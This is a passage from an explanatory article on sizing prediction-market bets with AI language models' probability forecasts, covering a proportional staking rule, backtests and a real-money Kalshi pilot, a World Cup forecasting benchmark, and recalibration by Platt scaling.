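Their rule can use any proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, the bettor takes a position of $2(p_k - q_k)$ contracts on each outcome $k$, where $p_k$ is the forecast and $q_k$ the price. A positive position means buying and a negative one means selling. Gu and colleagues prove that

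$$\text{expected profit} = \underbrace{S(p) - S(q)}_{\text{score gap}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{divergence}} - \text{liquidity loss}$$

Here $S$ is the expected Brier score, with squared errors summed over all outcomes and the sign reversed so that higher is better. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price. The liquidity loss is the extra cost of a large order, which uses up the cheapest offers and is then filled at worse prices.

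With a price of 0.5, a true chance of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.9, the forecast's expected score is −0.66 and the market's is −0.50, a gap of −0.16. The divergence is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the order does not move the price, the expected profit is therefore

$$-0.16 + 0.32 = 0.16$$

Counting the contracts directly gives the same answer. The bettor buys 0.8 contracts on the event and sells 0.8 on its opposite, and each position gains 0.1 per contract on average.

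So the bettor expects a profit even though the forecast is less accurate than the price. A calibrated forecast of 0.6 would have a score gap of 0.02 and a divergence of 0.02, for an expected profit of 0.04. The overconfident forecast earns four times as much because it buys four times as many contracts, and the expected return per dollar staked is 20% for both forecasts. The larger position also carries more risk, which the identity leaves out. If the position were 80% of the bettor's wealth, repeating the bet would end in ruin despite the positive expected return.

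Overconfidence also reduces the average profit when the bettor's own orders move the price. Some markets sell contracts through an automated market maker, a formula that raises the price with each purchase. Gu and colleagues show that in these markets the liquidity loss exactly cancels the divergence, so the average profit depends only on the score gap. A bettor who keeps buying until the price reaches 0.9 pays an average of 0.7 for contracts worth 0.6 and loses 0.16 in total. Stopping at 0.6 would earn 0.02.

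The identity also holds for actual outcomes added up over many markets, where the sizes of the stakes matter most. Suppose a model forecasts five events, all priced at 0.5. It gives a probability of 0.55 to four of them, none of which happens, and 0.9 to the fifth, which happens. The model's Brier score is 0.244, slightly better than the market's 0.25. Staking $12 on each event would lose $36. Staking in proportion to the disagreement, with $5 on each of the first four and $40 on the fifth, would gain $20.

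Gu and colleagues also prove that their proportional rule is essentially the only one that guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecast has the better score. This adds little for a single yes-or-no event, since any bet on the right side of the price has a positive expected profit, but it matters more with several outcomes. In one of their examples, the prices of three outcomes are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the forecasts are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the true chances are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The forecast is poor but closer to the truth than the prices are. The Kelly rule loses 28 cents per dollar on average, while the proportional rule makes an average profit of 0.14. The guarantee does not cover how large or how risky the profit is.

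### The test on 94,453 forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts of events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They count 18 models, but only 14 are distinct, because some are the same model with a different prompt. The data include the buying and selling prices at the time of each forecast and the outcome of each event. The simulation assumed that the bets did not move prices.

The table shows the percentage return on the money staked, calculated from the reported gaps between rules. The first three entries had significantly better Brier scores than the market. The letter B marks one version of the prompt.

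| Betting rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake proportional to disagreement | 38.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 | 16.8 |
| Fixed budget, divided by a Kelly-like ratio | 14.6 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Equal stake on every market | 8.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Only the largest disagreement per event | 8.8 | −19.3 | −13.2 | −3.5 |
| Larger stakes on smaller disagreements | −0.3 | −4.6 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
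| Kelly rule, reinvesting the bankroll | −100 | −100 | about 1,250 | −100 |

Betting by the Kelly rule lost nearly the whole bankroll for 17 of the 18 entries and multiplied it more than twelvefold for the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference may be due to luck, since resampling the events gave Kelly results for Claude Fable 5 that ranged from total loss to a gain of more than a billion percent.

The huge gaps between the proportional rule and the Kelly rule exaggerate the proportional rule's advantage. The Kelly bettor reinvested the whole bankroll after each bet, while the other rules divided a fixed budget. The data also contain many forecasts of the same event made at different times. Staking 30% of a bankroll on one event several times is much riskier than Kelly betting is meant to be, because all those bets win or lose together.

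Among the fixed-budget rules, the proportional rule earned about 16 to 24 points more than the Kelly-like ratio for the most accurate entries. It had no clear advantage for the weaker entries, and with Gemma 4 31B it earned 4.5 points less. This fits the theory, since betting more on larger disagreements helps only if those disagreements contain real information.

Five of the 18 entries beat the market's Brier score, and all five made significant profits with the proportional rule. Of the other 13, only GPT-5.5 (B) made a significant profit. Its score gap lowered its return by 15.4 points, but its divergence added 32.2, for a return of 16.8%. Four more had gains too small to distinguish from zero, and eight lost money. If all 13 had true returns of zero and their results were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significantly profitable.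 The identity shows that a model can profit without beating the market's score, but these results are weak evidence that any particular model does so reliably.

The simulated returns may also be hard to earn in practice. In one case, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026. The price was 0.98, although a related contract implied that more than three inches was even more likely. Betting against more than two inches returned 1,900%. The inconsistent price may have been out of date, with few contracts for sale, but the simulation let the bettor buy as many as the betting rule required.

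### Low calibration error without profit

Gu and colleagues also report the ECE of 12 mostly older models and each model's return under its best version of the rule. GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.013 and lost 4.4%, while Gemini 3 had a slightly higher ECE of 0.017 and gained 14.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 had a much lower ECE than DeepSeek R1 (0.031 against 0.100) but lost more (12.8% against 5.4%). Standard errors of up to 9 points make the individual returns uncertain, but ECE should not predict profit anyway, because it doesn't account for the price.

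A bettor can lose money by relying on a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives many events a probability of 0.7, and 70% of them happen. Half of these events have a market price of 0.8, and 80% of those happen. The other half have a price of 0.5, and 60% of those happen. On the events priced at 0.8, a bettor who trusts the model bets against a correct price and can expect to earn nothing before fees. On those priced at 0.5, a bettor using the Kelly rule stakes 40% of the bankroll instead of the correct 20%, so the bankroll slowly shrinks.

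A bettor acts when the forecast and the price disagree, and the price often reflects information that the forecast lacks. Forecasts that are calibrated overall can therefore be miscalibrated on the events the bettor chooses. The same problem arose in Microsoft's advertising system, where filters selected ads using information that the relevance score lacked. To size bets correctly, the bettor needs forecasts that are calibrated among events with the same forecast and the same price.

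Many models fail this test. For seven of the 12, the share of bets won fell from over 50% when forecast and price were close to below 30% when they differed by about 0.5. Their bets lost 17% where the difference was between 0.5 and 0.7, and 57% where it was between 0.7 and 0.9. Bets at the largest differences were profitable because of a few long-shot wins. For models like these, stakes that rise more slowly with the difference can be safer. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, a version of their rule based on the logarithmic score lost the least when the forecaster was worse than the market, while the Brier version earned the most when the forecaster was better.

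### Two hundred dollars on Kalshi

In April and May 2026, Gu and colleagues ran their rule on Kalshi with real money. Every two hours for 26 days, Gemini 3 searched the web and forecast eligible markets, and a program adjusted its positions. The program filled 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26 in fees and turned $200 into $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain would have been 24%.

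Two markets account for about 40% of the profit. In one, contracts paid out if the US petroleum reserve was above 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced large sales, so the price was 12 cents. Gemini 3's forecast took into account that the official figure would give the reserve's level before the first shipments left. The program bought 81 contracts and sold them the next day at 87 cents, for a profit of $60.75.

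That was a good forecast, but a month with one such trade is weak evidence about an average month. The pilot shows that the rule can work with real fees and gaps between buying and selling prices, but not that the returns would hold up with larger orders. Buying 81 contracts at 12 cents costs less than ten dollars, and someone trying to buy 80,000 would probably have pushed the price up long before finishing.

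### Four models at the World Cup

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. The researchers settled the bets at bookmakers' odds, whose implied probabilities added up to about 105% on average, so a bettor with no advantage could expect to lose about 5% of the money staked.

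| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Bets | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.116 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 0.111 | 55 | $1,471 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.068 | 103 | $8,660 | 3.7% |
| Grok | 0.471 | 0.097 | 104 | $6,305 | 10.3% |
| Bookmakers' odds, $100 on every favourite | 0.469 | not reported | 104 | $10,400 | 10.0% |

The Brier scores here add up the squared errors for three outcomes, so a forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one-third would score 0.667. No model scored better than the betting odds. All four models picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the odds.

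Claude and Grok had almost identical Brier scores, but their returns differed by 28 points because they bet differently. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the favourite and lost 24% on them. Grok bet against the favourite in only five matches. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market lost money for every model, but in their own results Grok earned a 33% return on those five bets.

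All four models were underconfident about their top picks. Underconfidence in a favourite can lead a model to bet on the other outcomes instead of holding back. If the odds imply a 62% chance for the favourite and a model estimates 55%, the other 7 percentage points go to the draw and the underdog, which then look underpriced. This may be why Claude, which had the highest ECE, so often bet against favourites.

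The sample is too small to rank the models, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. With equal stakes, the standard error of the return would be roughly 8 points for Grok and 14 for Claude, and the unequal stakes actually used make it larger. No model's return is clearly different from zero. The calibration results are also uncertain. With 104 matches spread evenly over five bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.08.

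The four models also don't provide four independent tests, because they made nearly the same picks in the same matches. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Those with implied chances near 62% won 78% of the time, so the bookmakers looked underconfident too. Some of the study's findings depend less on luck, including that the models made almost the same forecasts but differed greatly in how much they staked and how often they bet against the market.

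### Pushing hedged forecasts outward

Other studies differ on whether models are too confident or too cautious about future events. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nel that found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions, and mostly less accurate than always forecasting the average frequency. Alur and colleagues found that the Bridgewater system's forecasts stayed too close to 50%, so it might give a 60% forecast for an event with a true chance of 85%. Differences in the questions, the models and their access to news could all contribute to the conflicting results, and harder questions tend to produce more overconfidence than easy ones.

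Alur and colleagues suggest that preference training taught the models to hedge, but they did not test this, and preference training usually made models overconfident on exam questions. Another possible cause is averaging, since the system combines ten forecasts. If different runs find different evidence for the same outcome, the combined evidence justifies more confidence than the average forecast expresses. Moving the superforecasters' median away from 50% also made it more accurate, by almost the same amount, so hedging is not specific to AI systems.

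To correct the hedging, Alur and colleagues used Platt scaling with a fixed coefficient of $\sqrt 3$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \sqrt 3\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This has the same effect as temperature scaling at about 0.58. It leaves 0.5 unchanged, raises 0.6 to 0.67 and 0.85 to 0.95, and lowers probabilities under 0.5 in the same way. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The coefficient came from earlier theoretical work. Fitting it on a different set of questions instead improved the score only to 0.110.

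Corrections such as Platt scaling can also distort comparisons with people. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier system that scored 0.0934 after Platt scaling, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. The system had scored 0.0999 before the correction, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

Moving the forecasts of Murphy's system towards 0.5 when repeated runs disagreed made them more accurate on a small set of Metaculus questions, but the best amount of this shrinkage on ForecastBench was zero. Murphy found that a single Platt correction for all questions pulled good extreme forecasts too far towards the middle, so he fitted a separate adjustment for each source of questions. These adjustments made no significant difference to the full system.

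A correction in the wrong direction can be expensive for a bettor. Applying the $\sqrt 3$ coefficient to the overconfident forecast of 0.9 raises it to 0.98. At a price of 0.5 and a true chance of 0.6, the Kelly rule would then stake 96% of the bankroll, which would shrink by about 57% a bet, compared with 25% without the correction. The same correction would raise a forecast of 0.55 to 0.59, close to the true chance.

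Recalibration can also reverse a bet. Suppose the price is 0.65 and the forecast is 0.60, so the bettor bets against the event. If recalibration raises the forecast to 0.67, the bettor bets on the event instead.

Taking a weighted average of the forecast and the price avoids this reversal, because the result always stays on the forecast's side of the price. With the weights that worked best for the Bridgewater system on actively traded markets, a forecast of 0.9 at a price of 0.5 becomes about 0.63. The Kelly stake falls from 80% to 26% of the bankroll, and if the true chance is 0.6, the bankroll grows by about 1.8% a bet. Those weights come from one system's record, so another forecaster would have to estimate its own from past forecasts and the prices at the time.
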